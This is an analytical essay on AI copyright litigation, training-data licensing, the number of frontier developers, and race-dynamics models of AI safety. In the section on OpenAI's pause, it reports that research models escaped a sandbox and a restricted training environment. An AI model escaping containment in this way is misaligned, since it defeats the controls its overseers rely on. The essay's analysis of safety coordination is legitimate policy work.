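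Brookings also warns that Google and Microsoft are on both sides of the market, because their AI answers draw readers away from publishers' websites and they run systems through which publishers hope to replace the lost income. Most of the independent intermediaries depend on venture capital and could be bought by a large technology company. A marketplace run by Microsoft might still sell to Microsoft's competitors, but Microsoft would see what they bought.

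### Paying for access

Some deals would exist even if copyright posed no risk, because publishers can charge for access to paywalled archives and live feeds. The mix has shifted toward such deals. In 2024, most announced deals included training. By September 2026, Kelly estimated that training was the emphasis in only 40 to 50 percent. Deals for live access or attribution rose from two in 2023 to 18 in 2025, and he projected 34 for 2026. The reported Anthropic deal, for instance, covers election results, which no model could have learned in advance.

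Developers also spend heavily on data that nobody could copy from the web. Mercor pays experts in law, medicine and other fields to produce training material for AI laboratories. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas put its annual revenue at about $450 million, around twice the combined annual rate of the priced licensing deals above. Much of that money pays for the experts' time, and these purchases have little to do with copyright liability.

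Technical barriers may create some of the demand for licences. In July 2025 Cloudflare gave websites new tools to block AI crawlers. Media and the Machine's *AI Content Deals Hit New High* counted 10 deals before that change and 22 afterwards. The comparison is weak because the 10 must cover only a short period, given that Kelly recorded 40 deals in 2023 and 2024 alone. Legal risk was also changing, since Alsup's ruling and the *Bartz* settlement both came within a few months of Cloudflare's change.

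Developers that pay for live access to publishers' content may also be trying to avoid liability, since the publishers suing OpenAI object to live use as well as to training. One contract often covers training, live use and relief from the threat of a lawsuit without pricing them separately. Spending on licences therefore should not all be treated as a cost of liability, though it might fall if developers won in court.

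Google was reportedly seeking broader rights from publishers in June 2026, including for training, despite the data it already holds (MediaPost's *Google Looks To Reportedly Broaden Publisher Licensing Deals* (2026)). If developers won on fair use, a newcomer could train on the open web without paying for the data, but would still lack any paywalled content Google had licensed.

### How deals affect the fair use defence

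Copyright owners can also use every training licence as an argument in court. Early in its litigation with music publishers, Anthropic submitted an economist's opinion that a competitive market in training licences would be "impracticable". Barcott (2025), in *How the Emerging Market for AI Training Data*, argues that the HarperCollins price and the wave of news deals have disproved this. He reasons that if others pay for the same use, a developer that takes the work for free causes a measurable loss. Barcott has a stake in the outcome, because developers trained on his books and he has signed up with an agency that sells training rights.

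The usual objection is that this reasoning is circular. Whether a developer owes a fee depends on whether its copying is fair use, so a court that counts the unpaid fee as market harm, and rejects fair use on that basis, has already assumed that the developer owed it. By that logic, every defendant would lose the fourth factor, because an owner can always say it would have charged for the use.

Courts count some lost licence fees, but not all, when they decide whether copying is fair use. In 1994, in *American Geophysical Union v. Texaco*, the Second Circuit held that scientists at an oil company could not freely photocopy journal articles. It counted lost fees only in markets that were "traditional, reasonable, or likely to be developed". Photocopying met that test because the Copyright Clearance Center already sold licences for it. The court accepted that unlicensed copying is harder to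 defend as fair use when there is an easy way to pay for it.

In *Thomson Reuters v. Ross*, 15 legal scholars applied the same idea to AI. Aistars, Brauneis and colleagues (2025) argued in *Brief for Amici Curiae Professors* that counting lost training fees was not circular because "a vibrant and rapidly developing market exists". They added that Thomson Reuters' refusal to license Ross did not affect this argument, since an owner may decline to deal with a competitor. On this view, a start-up can lose its defence because a licensing market exists, even if the owner refuses to license to it.

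The argument has a serious weakness where the use is transformative. In 2006 the Second Circuit let a publisher reproduce small images of concert posters in a history of the Grateful Dead, even though the publisher had paid other owners for similar images and had tried to license these. The court held that owners cannot keep others out of a transformative market by showing that they sell licences in it. Judges Alsup and Chhabria both rejected lost training fees as market harm in 2025, although they disagreed about market dilution. The OpenAI case is in the Second Circuit, so Judge Stein has to reconcile the *Texaco* and Grateful Dead decisions.

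The licensing deals will therefore matter most if he finds the purpose of training only slightly transformative, or if he considers live retrieval separately. They are also uneven evidence, because a market in news archives does little to show that one exists for forum posts or out-of-print novels, and the price of permission to train cannot be worked out from a fee that also covers live access.

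If a court accepts the deals as evidence, plaintiffs could cite OpenAI's own 24 deals against it, but OpenAI can survive losing more cases than a start-up can. Suppose the deals raise the chance of a ruinous judgment against the smaller developers from 10 to 20 percent. In the entry model, that increase reduces their number from four to three, although none of them signed a licence or paid a fee.

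## What has happened to the developers sued and to those beyond the courts' reach

According to the entry model, legal risk harms small developers most. Some of the lawsuits have run for years, so we can compare that prediction with what happened to the defendants. Most are still in business, and a few have grown enormously.

### Ross Intelligence

Three computer science students at the University of Toronto founded Ross after entering an IBM competition to find uses for its Watson computer, as Montgomery-Reeves recounts. According to the Law Gazette, the company raised $13.1 million over seven funding rounds from investors that included the start-up fund Y Combinator. Thomson Reuters sued in May 2020. Seven months later, the founders told customers in ROSS Intelligence's *Announcement* (2020) that the service would close at the end of January 2021.

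Ross complained that litigation was expensive but said it had insurance for its legal costs. It lacked money to run the business because the suit had left it "unable to raise another round of funding". The suit had also hurt its chances of finding a buyer, according to LawNext's *Legal research company ROSS to shut down* (2020). The legal bills therefore mattered less than the effect on investors. Anyone who invested in Ross in late 2020 would have been betting on a fair use ruling that came almost six years later and went against the company.

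The founders had an incentive to blame Thomson Reuters for the closure, and Ross had other problems too. It had raised little money in six years, and Thomson Reuters sued in the first months of the pandemic. But what happened to its competitors suggests that Ross gave up something valuable. The founders sent their customers to Casetext, Fastcase and vLex. In March 2023, Casetext launched an assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-4. No model that good had been available to Ross before it closed two years earlier. Thomson Reuters bought Casetext that summer for $650 million. Fastcase and vLex merged the same year, and the legal software company Clio bought the combined business for $1 billion in 2025.

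Sag describes Ross as bankrupt in *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence (Summary Judgement)*. Its founders had said the company would carry on without a product to fight the case. Thomson Reuters, the copyright owner, outlasted Ross and bought another competitor.

### Anthropic

Anthropic paid more than a hundred times as much to settle *Bartz* as Ross ever raised. The lawyer Tod Cohen noted in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reaches $1.5 Billion Author Copyright Settlement* that the settlement was less than 1 percent of Anthropic's valuation when the parties announced it in September 2025. Cohen also said that Anthropic had to delete the pirated files but could keep its models. Lemley and Noti-Victor had feared that developers who lost in court would have to discard their models and start again.

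Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its stock market listing, is dated 26 October 2026. Its risk section runs to nearly 100 pages, according to *Anthropic’s IPO S1 defends fair use in acquiring & using training data* (2026), a post on the AI copyright blog ChatGPTIsEatingtheWorld. Anthropic told investors that courts in the United States and elsewhere had not settled how copyright applies to training, and that it believed in good faith that its own conduct was fair use. The disclosure is a warning to shareholders, but it could also help Anthropic argue in court that any infringement was not wilful.

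Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion, according to the prospectus figures in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026). The settlement equals 1.1 percent of the remaining cash. In November the company raised another $81.3 billion, a record for a stock market listing, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The opening price briefly valued it at more than $2 trillion (Constantin, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*, 2026). The shares closed 17 percent above the offer price, although American share indexes had fallen to seven-month lows (Stan, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, 2026).

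Investors bought the shares while music publishers were still suing Anthropic. Universal's publishing arm and others sued in January 2026 over more than 20,000 songs, seeking more than $3 billion, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic confidentially files for IPO*. They also sued Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, personally, just as the record labels had sued some founders of music start-ups. A judge dismissed these claims in early November but allowed the publishers to amend them (Law360's *Anthropic And CEO Beat Lyric Infringement Claims, For Now*). Sony's and Warner's publishers had filed their own suit by 1 September over "tens of thousands" of songs. They want up to $150,000 for each song and $25,000 for each time Anthropic removed copyright information (Hong (2026), in *Sony and Warner Music sue Anthropic over alleged theft*).

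If both groups won the maximum for 20,000 songs each, and the second group also won $25,000 per song, Anthropic would owe $6.5 billion, about 5 percent of the cash it had before the listing. That would be a serious loss, but it would not come close to putting the company out of business.

### The other defendants

The table compares the positions of eight developers at the time of their first major copyright suit with their later positions. The valuations come from funding rounds or share prices at the time.

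| Developer | First major suit | Size at the time | Main result | Later position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ross | May 2020 | $13.1 million raised | Lost on fair use | Closed in January 2021 |
| Stability AI | January 2023 | Worth about $1 billion | Largely won in the UK | Needed a rescue in 2024 |
| Midjourney | January 2023 | No outside investors | No ruling on fair use | Still in business |
| OpenAI | June 2023 | Worth about $29 billion | Ruling pending | Worth $852 billion in March 2026 |
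| Meta | July 2023 | Worth about $750 billion | Won *Kadrey*; publishers have since sued | Still training models |
| Anthropic | October 2023 | Worth about $4 billion | Paid $1.5 billion | Worth about $1.7 trillion |
| Suno | June 2024 | Worth about $500 million | Settled with Warner | Worth $2.45 billion in November 2025 |
| Udio | June 2024 | $10 million raised | Settled with Universal and Warner | In business, without downloads |

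Ross and Udio had raised similar amounts when copyright owners sued them, but only Ross shut down. The record labels were willing to license Udio on terms they set, while Thomson Reuters would not license Ross, a direct competitor. A small developer's survival may therefore depend less on its lawyers than on whether the copyright owner would rather license its work to the developer or force the product off the market.

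Among the defendants other than Ross, Stability AI came closest to failing, but copyright does not seem to have been the main reason. In the first quarter of 2024 it reportedly lost more than $30 million on sales of less than $5 million, and it owed about $100 million to suppliers, chiefly for computing. Its founder resigned as chief executive in March. The investors who rescued it that June included Sean Parker, who became its executive chairman and had co-founded Napster, a music service that shut down after a copyright suit.

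Midjourney never took venture capital, so it could not lose investors as Ross did. Its sales reached about $300 million in 2024, according to the complaint Disney and Universal filed against it in 2025. A company that can fund itself from sales from the start is much less exposed to this problem. Few AI companies have done this, and no frontier developer has except as part of an established technology company.

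OpenAI faces the largest potential bill of any defendant. NPR's *AI giant Anthropic prepares to sell stock to the public* (2026) gives OpenAI's valuation as $852 billion. The $8.1 billion statutory minimum on the publishers' count of works would be about 1 percent of that, and the $34 billion implied by the *Bartz* price about 4 percent. OpenAI would have to pay in cash, but it could probably raise either amount. Only an award near the top of the statutory range would threaten its existence. In City AM's *OpenAI could face more hurdles for IPO than Anthropic*, a commentator, Bason, argues that the impossibility of estimating the loss is a bigger problem for OpenAI's own listing than the chance of losing. Litigation also takes years, and OpenAI could not easily delay its listing until the cases end.

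These eight companies are a biased sample. Copyright owners prefer to sue developers that have money or users, and the table omits companies that never started because their founders feared a lawsuit. The table is good evidence that a lawsuit rarely destroys a developer that is already well funded, but it doesn't show how many others were deterred.

### How many developers are near the frontier

Counting the developers near the frontier is a better way to check whether potential entrants have stayed out, because the count includes companies that nobody has sued. The result depends on how "near" is defined. One reasonable test is whether a developer's best released model matches the best one available six months earlier, and a looser test allows a year.

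The 2023 counts below use MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. OpenAI's GPT-3.5, the best public model at the end of 2022, scored 70 percent on it. The 2024 and 2025 counts use GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions. The one-year standard on that exam was about 42 percent at the end of 2024 (GPT-4 Turbo's score) and 78 percent at the end of 2025 (the score of OpenAI's o1). Because one exam is a crude measure, a developer with a score near the standard could be misclassified.

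| | Within six months of the best | Within a year of the best |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2023 | 1 | About 9 |
| End of 2024 | 4 | About 12 |
| End of 2025 | 4 | About 10 |
| Late 2026 | At least 3 | At least 5 |

OpenAI was alone in the leading group at the end of 2023, since Google had announced a model to rival GPT-4 but had not released it. A year later Anthropic, Google and Alibaba had joined it. By the end of 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had replaced Alibaba. By late 2026 scores on the science exam were too close to 100 percent to separate the best developers, so the last row gives a minimum rather than a count on the same test. It includes Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in the first column and adds Moonshot and Alibaba in the second, where the change from ten to five does not show a real decline.

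American copyright suits against AI developers rose from a handful in early 2023 to more than 30 by February 2025, by Sag's count, and more than 50 by Dorrell's. Over the same period the leading group grew from one developer to three or four and then stopped growing, while the wider group grew and then shrank a little. If lawsuits were driving developers out of the frontier, the leading group should have shrunk rather than grown.

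The changes in the wider group do not fit the entrenchment argument well either. About seven American developers met the one-year standard at the end of 2024 and four at the end of 2025, or five counting Amazon, a borderline case. Meta, Microsoft and perhaps Amazon fell behind, although they were among the companies best able to pay for data. Microsoft could sell OpenAI's models, so it had less need for its own. Meta's Llama 4 disappointed users in April 2025, two months before the company won *Kadrey*. Anthropic and OpenAI stayed in front, although they had no older business to subsidise their licences.

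Smaller American developers mostly quit frontier training because it had become too expensive. Inflection AI had raised about $1.5 billion when Microsoft hired most of its staff in March 2024. Amazon did the same with Adept three months later, and Adept said that training its own general models would have meant spending much of its attention on fundraising. Google hired the founders of Character.AI that August, and none of the three startups blamed copyright.

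Computing costs are large enough to explain these exits. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion over several years, and the *Bartz* settlement is about 0.2 percent of that. New companies still found investors while the suits were pending. Thinking Machines Lab, founded by former OpenAI staff, raised $2 billion in July 2025 before it had released a product. We can't tell whether more such companies would have appeared under a clearer law, but not all newcomers were short of money.

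### Training rules in other countries

A developer can be near the frontier without its training being subject to American copyright law. Countries differ a good deal in what training they allow.

**Japan** has let developers copy works for data analysis, including commercial analysis, since 2019. The purpose must not be to let people enjoy the work itself, and the copying must not unreasonably harm the copyright owner's interests.

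**Singapore** has a similar exception, enacted in 2021. Developers need lawful access to the works, but copyright owners cannot override the exception by contract.

**The European Union** lets commercial developers copy material they can lawfully access unless the owner has opted out. The EU's AI Act also requires anyone who sells a general-purpose model in Europe to have a policy for respecting these opt-outs and to publish a summary of the training data.

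**The United Kingdom** has an exception only for non-commercial research. Its government proposed an opt-out system like the EU's in December 2024, then retreated from it after musicians, authors and other creators objected.

**China** has no specific exception for training. Its 2023 rules require companies offering generative AI to the public to use lawful sources and respect intellectual property, but the sums at stake have been small. In February 2024 a Guangzhou court ordered an AI service to pay 10,000 yuan, about $1,400, for generating pictures of the superhero Ultraman.

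These rules give a developer some choice about where to train. Getty Images sued Stability AI in London but dropped its claim over training during the trial because it could not show that Stability had trained its model in Britain. An American developer that lost on fair use could try to collect data and train in Tokyo or Singapore. A start-up could do the same by renting foreign servers. Any such developer would have to keep the copying out of the United States from the beginning, because moving a dataset already collected in California would not undo the first copy.

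Recital 106 of the AI Act states that a developer selling a model in the EU should respect the EU's copyright opt-outs wherever the training took place, so that nobody gains an advantage from laxer rules elsewhere. Constantin (2026), in *Justice Department sides with OpenAI in publishers' copyright fight*, contrasts this recital with the US government's position that American developers need to be free of licence fees to compete with foreign ones.

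A recital explains a law but does not create duties by itself. The binding text requires only a policy on opt-outs and does not make all training abroad an infringement. A regulator enforces this requirement with fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and copyright owners get no damages under it. The requirement applies to open-weight models, so a Chinese developer cannot avoid it by giving its model away. It is unclear whether Europe could collect a fine from a company with no office or customers there.

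### Chinese models and their American users

Constantin reported that *The New York Times* rejected the Justice Department's warning that licence fees would help foreign competitors. Graham James, a spokesman for the newspaper, said that the administration was siding with a handful of trillion-dollar companies and that these companies simply need to pay fairly. The department and the newspaper could both be right, because a licence fee that the largest American companies can easily afford may still help a foreign developer that pays nothing.

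DeepSeek shows how much legal exposure can differ between developers. In its 2024 paper on DeepSeek-VL, a model that interprets images and text, the company wrote that it had taken 860,000 English and 180,000 Chinese e-books from Anna's Archive, a shadow library. At the *Bartz* rate of about $3,100 a book, the English books alone would cost $2.7 billion, so an American developer would be very unlikely to publish such a disclosure now.

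American companies can use the resulting models without paying for the books either. Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, said in October 2025 that the company's customer service agent relied heavily on Alibaba's Qwen. The company behind Cursor, a programming tool, built one of its models on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Both could have rented an American model but chose Chinese ones because they were good enough, cheaper and easier to adapt.

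The number of Chinese developers within a year of the frontier rose from about four at the end of 2024 to six at the end of 2025. During that year no American court made a frontier developer pay for training as such, and Anthropic's settlement was over pirated copies. American developers were still training largely for free, so the Chinese models' success should not be credited to American copyright law.

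They do show what American customers could turn to if the law became stricter. In the entry model, if every frontier developer had to pay $10 billion for data, the market would shrink from four firms to three. If only American developers had to pay, a fourth firm would still earn $20 billion in sales, which is too little to cover an American newcomer's costs of $25 billion but enough to cover a foreign one's costs of $15 billion. The market would keep four equal firms and an HHI of 2,500, but new entry would move abroad. Measured concentration would rise among American developers but not across all the models that American companies can use.

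The example makes foreign entry look too easy in some respects. A developer that gives its model away does not earn $20 billion from it, so it needs another business, such as Alibaba's cloud services, or patient investors. Banks and government contractors may refuse to use Chinese models on security grounds, whatever they cost. The best Chinese models also depend partly on American ones. In February 2026 Anthropic accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using fraudulent accounts to collect about 16 million exchanges with Claude and train on them. If that practice is important to their progress, a law that slowed American developers would slow the Chinese ones as well.

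### Whether US courts could reach an imported model

US copyright law generally covers copying inside the United States. A company that downloads American novels in Hangzhou and trains on them there has probably not infringed a US copyright. To win in an American court, the copyright owner would have to point to an infringing act in the United States.

Copyright owners can most easily sue a developer that trained its model abroad over the model's output. Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. Discovery sued MiniMax in California in September 2025, alleging that its video service gave American users pictures of the studios' characters. A US court can hear such a claim even if the training took place in another country. Collecting damages is harder if the company keeps its assets outside the United States. Investors did not seem very worried by the suit, and MiniMax raised about $620 million in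 a Hong Kong listing four months after it was filed.

Open-weight models are harder for copyright owners to challenge, because the developer may have no American customers and no control over what people generate. The owner would then have to argue that the model file is a copy of the works, so that everyone who downloads it in the United States makes another. Two European courts ruled differently on this within a week of each other in November 2025. The High Court in London ruled against Getty because Stability's model did not store the pictures it was trained on. A court in Munich ruled against OpenAI because its models had memorised song lyrics, which the judges treated as copies inside the model. The rulings can be reconciled if the answer depends on how much each model has memorised, but that would require testing each model against each work.

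Customs law offers copyright owners little help. The US International Trade Commission can block infringing imports, but in 2015 an appeals court held in *ClearCorrect v. ITC* that this power covers physical goods and not digital files sent over the internet. An owner could seek an injunction against the American websites that host the model, but this would not remove copies people had already downloaded.

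The American companies that use the models could still be sued, because their offices and bank accounts are within the courts' reach. If a court followed the Munich ruling and found that a model had memorised 1,000 registered books, each company that downloaded it could owe at least $750,000, or $200,000 if it had no reason to suspect infringement. A large company could afford that, but its lawyers might still forbid the download. The same would apply to open-weight models made in America. Companies that now run either kind would have a reason to go back to renting a model from a developer that covers its customers' legal losses, which large American developers are best able to do.

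## The argument that fewer frontier developers would be safer

Fewer frontier developers would probably mean higher prices and less choice for customers. The safety argument for accepting this is that competition pushes developers to cut safety effort to avoid falling behind, a problem known as race dynamics. If this pressure comes from the number of rivals, having fewer of them should reduce it.

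### The race model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, gives the clearest formal version of the argument. In its model, *n* teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability *c* between 0 and a maximum µ, then chooses a level of safety *s* from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins.

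The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 1 − *e* if a rival's does, and 0 if there is a disaster, where *e* is the team's enmity towards the others. A team with *e* = 0 doesn't care who wins, while a team with *e* = 1 finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

The higher the maximum µ, the more ability matters compared with risk-taking. When µ is 0.1, the weakest team can overtake the strongest by giving up slightly more than a tenth of its precautions. When µ is 10, a team that gives up all its precautions makes up only a tenth of the largest possible gap in ability.

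Armstrong and his co-authors look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team could gain by changing only its own. In the simplest case, nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. All the teams then choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth s to the team and a rival's victory is worth s(1 − e), so the team gains se each time it wins instead of a rival. The cost is an extra risk of disaster, ε, which matters only if the team wins. Gain and cost balance when

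ε × se/µ = ε/n, which gives s = µ/(en)

The chance of disaster is 1 − µ/(en), or zero if µ is at least en, because safety can't exceed 1. Adding teams raises the risk because each team is less likely to win. Its precautions are therefore less likely to affect the outcome, while the benefit of gaining ground stays the same.

### What the teams know about each other

The results change if each team knows its own capability *x* but not the other teams'. Each team then chooses s = x/(en − e + 1), again up to a maximum of 1. More capable teams take more precautions because they expect to win anyway.

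If every team's capability is public, only the gap Δ between the two most capable teams matters. If the leader's safety level is s, the runner-up can overtake only by choosing a safety level below s − Δ, which makes winning worth slightly less than s − Δ to it. Staying behind is worth s(1 − e). The runner-up therefore does better by overtaking whenever s is greater than Δ/e, and the leader prevents this by lowering its own safety to Δ/e.

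The table shows the chance of disaster for two and five teams at full enmity (e = 1), calculated from the formulas in *Racing to the Precipice*.

| Capabilities each team knows | Two teams, µ = 2 | Five teams, µ = 2 | Two teams, µ = 10 | Five teams, µ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% | 1.3% | 0.5% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 9.7% | 22% |

Five teams are more dangerous than two in most of these cases. The exception is the middle row at µ = 10, where only weak teams take risks and the winner among five teams is less likely to be weak than the winner between two. At full enmity, this reversal occurs only when µ is above about 7.3, where the risk is already below 2.5 percent, so it weakens the general argument only slightly.

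The table also shows the paper's most surprising finding, that information about capabilities can increase the danger. With two teams and µ = 2, the risk rises from zero to 33 percent when teams learn their own capabilities, and to 42 percent when they also learn each other's. A leader that knows a rival is close behind has a definite reason to cut corners. When enmity is low, public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge, but having no information is always at least as safe as either.

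Frontier developers know roughly how their models compare with their rivals' because they all publish test scores for each model they release, though unreleased models are harder to judge. Hiding results would reduce this knowledge, but Armstrong and colleagues point out that secrecy can also prevent the trust that agreements need.

These percentages are not forecasts, because nobody has measured µ or e for real developers. The model has a single race with a single winner, whereas frontier developers share a market and release new models every few months. In the model, only the winning team can cause a disaster, which leaves out one of the main reasons to worry about having many developers.

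### The unilateralist's curse

*The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013) describes a group of agents who can each take a step that would affect all the others. Even if every agent wants only the common good, the step will happen too often if each follows its own judgement, because it takes only one agent, and the one most likely to act is the one that has most overestimated the benefits. Releasing the parameters of a dangerous model is a good example, since the developer can't recall the copies.

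Suppose that each of n developers independently has a 5 percent chance of making a reckless release. The chance that at least one of them does so is

1 − 0.95ⁿ

This is about 14 percent for three developers and 40 percent for ten.

This calculation depends on developers making mistakes independently. If they all relied on the same flawed safety test, they would all make the same mistake, and the chance of a mistake would be 5 percent whether there were three developers or ten. Real developers fall between these two cases because they share many methods but differ in their commercial interests and their attitudes to open release.

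Each developer's 5 percent chance of a reckless release is not fixed either. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the risk depends heavily on the builders' choices, and rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a set probability of disaster. Ten careful developers with a 1 percent chance each would produce at least one reckless release 9.6 percent of the time, less often than three developers at 5 percent.

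*Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, disputes the view that the unilateralist's curse affects every kind of agent. A developer that knows others face the same decision can demand stronger evidence before it acts. But to keep the overall risk at 5 percent, each of ten developers would have to reduce its own risk to about 0.5 percent. Companies competing for customers are unlikely to do that.

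*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* goes further and defends acting alone. The same arithmetic applies to useful acts. If each developer had a 5 percent chance of revealing a danger that the others preferred to hide, the public would be much more likely to hear about it with ten developers than with three.

### Agreements, inspections and leads

Having fewer developers could also make it easier to agree on safety measures. Three companies form three pairs of rivals that must trust each other, while ten form 45. If each company independently has a 90 percent chance of keeping an agreement, the chance that all of them keep it is 73 percent with three companies and 35 percent with ten. An agreement can survive one violation, but in a close race the other companies may stop complying in response.

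Having fewer developers would also make inspection easier, though the gain is smaller. Amodei has proposed that outside evaluators work inside each frontier developer with "ongoing, employee-like access", including offices, badges and company laptops, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Qualified evaluators are scarce, and ten developers would need far more of them than three. But each large developer may train its models in several data centres, so halving the number of companies would not necessarily halve the number of places to inspect.

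Finally, a developer with a long lead can slow down to be more cautious and still stay ahead for some time. Suppose it is six months ahead of its closest rival. If it slows to half the rival's pace, the rival catches up after a year. If it slows to three quarters of the rival's pace, the rival catches up after two years. With a lead of only two weeks, a developer that slows to half pace loses its lead in a month.

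The lead that matters may be over a foreign developer. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wants American developers to slow down but thinks they can do so only as much as their lead over China allows. Merging two American companies might extend that lead if they combined their staff and computers, but closing one would not.

### The September agreement to slow down

Events in September 2026 tested these claims. Amodei published his essay on 12 September, and within nine hours Elon Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had endorsed it. The heads of the four biggest American laboratories then all supported a slower pace, as Berkowitz notes in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026). The wider industry was openly divided within four days, according to ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026). This supports the view that a few leaders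 can agree on a principle more easily than a whole industry can.

The principle was harder to put into practice. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) had already described the problem in July. In a prisoner's dilemma, everyone would be better off if all held back, but each does better by pressing on, whatever the others do. At a staff meeting, Altman raised the idea of a voluntary pause alongside rival laboratories, but Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, thought agreement might be difficult.

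On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed a White House accord on AI safety. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) describe it as voluntary in *AISN #83*. It centres on independent audits and "robust internal controls", according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Getting six signatures in 17 days is quick compared with international treaties. But all the signatories were American, and Chinese developers were within a year of the frontier.

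Competition law complicates agreements to slow down, because it is normally illegal for competitors to jointly restrict what they sell. The fewer and larger the companies are, the more they look like a cartel. Altman said that OpenAI did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption before working on safety. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and wrote that if they didn't, people would know their proposal was "just another bid for regulatory capture".

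### OpenAI's pause

OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, as it describes in *Managing frontier AI risk*, though not because of any agreement. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) links the decision to a research model's escape from a restricted training environment on 20 September.

The company had also paused some frontier training in August, after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, an isolated computer system meant to contain it (Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published that month, also cited early evidence suggesting that its next model, Astra, might reach the company's "Critical" threshold for hacking ability.

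Under the race model, a pause looks irrational for a developer with close rivals, but OpenAI paused. One explanation is that an accident can bring a company lawsuits, new regulation or the loss of staff long before anyone wins the race. The model leaves out these penalties, so it probably overstates how willing developers are to take visible risks.

The pause also did OpenAI little harm, since eleven days is about 6 percent of a six-month lead. OpenAI was short of computing power in September and had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan, so it may have been able to use the idle training computers for other work. The August pause also delayed Astra only briefly. Two weeks after announcing that pause, OpenAI said it would soon release the model broadly while limiting its strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts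 customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

OpenAI's pause is hard to attribute to the small number of frontier developers. The company was reacting to failures of its own containment, and it might have paused even with ten close rivals. The pause shows that a leading developer can stop briefly without an agreement, but a much longer pause would better test whether it can do so without losing too much ground to rivals.

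### The cryptography findings

The best example of coordination between two developers is the joint statement that Anthropic (2026) published with OpenAI on 5 December. The companies said their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government and consulted it about what to disclose. They had also restricted access to the findings, and they withheld their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries.

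Two companies can keep a secret like this more easily than ten. As in the unilateralist's curse, the risk grows with the number of companies. If each independently had a 5 percent chance of disclosing the secret prematurely, the chance that at least one would do so is 9.75 percent for two companies and about 40 percent for ten. Withholding the dates also makes it harder for rivals to work out how far ahead the two companies are, and in the race model that kind of ignorance makes the race safer.

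But a larger group had coordinated three days earlier, when eight technology companies, including Google, Apple, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI, issued a joint statement backing the National Security Agency's call for faster encryption upgrades (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026, *The world is not ending*). Supporting an upgrade is a much smaller sacrifice for a company than giving up research, so the statement is only modest evidence that eight companies could manage a harder agreement.

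On 7 December, *AI Research Into Cryptography Is Paused* (Mowshowitz, 2026) cited Reuters' confirmation that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had paused their research into breaking encryption. Axios had reported that the Trump administration asked them to. The NSA has disputed reports that it requested a pause, according to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026). Whoever requested it, a pause within days would have been much harder to arrange among ten leading laboratories than among three.

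Shafi Goldwasser, an MIT cryptographer and Turing Award winner, doubts that such restraint achieves much. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) supports careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research. She argues that no one can assume mathematical discoveries will stay inside national borders or "a handful of AI laboratories". She co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but the facts support her argument. Two companies found weaknesses separately within a few months, so a third could well do the same, and the companies acknowledge that not all such laboratories are American.

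If Goldwasser is right, a pause among three developers lasts only as long as their lead over the fourth. Such a pause can still help if defenders need a short, fixed period to prepare. Anthropic and OpenAI, for instance, plan to move their systems to new encryption standards by mid-2027. A pause with no end date would be much harder to justify, because it would stop the developers most likely to warn the public and let everyone else continue.

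### Two close rivals

The main reply to this argument is that two close rivals may race as hard as ten. Dave Karpf, who writes about technology companies' manifestos, describes the present market as a handful of companies in "an outright race" for customers and investors' money. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) calls this a recipe for the worst possible outcomes. In early September, OpenAI and Anthropic behaved much as he would expect. Anthropic was courting customers while OpenAI was restricting Astra, and both were thinking about their stock market listings.

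The race model supports this reply. When capabilities are public, the leader's safety is Δ/e, which does not depend on the number of teams. If the best two teams are 0.1 apart at full enmity, the chance of disaster is 90 percent, whether they are alone or have eight others behind them. The number of teams matters only because it affects the average gap between the best two, which is µ/(n + 1). With µ = 2, that gap is 0.67 for two teams, 0.33 for five and 0.18 for ten. These averages assume that each team's capability is random, but if the eight weakest of ten teams drop out, the gap between the best two does not change.

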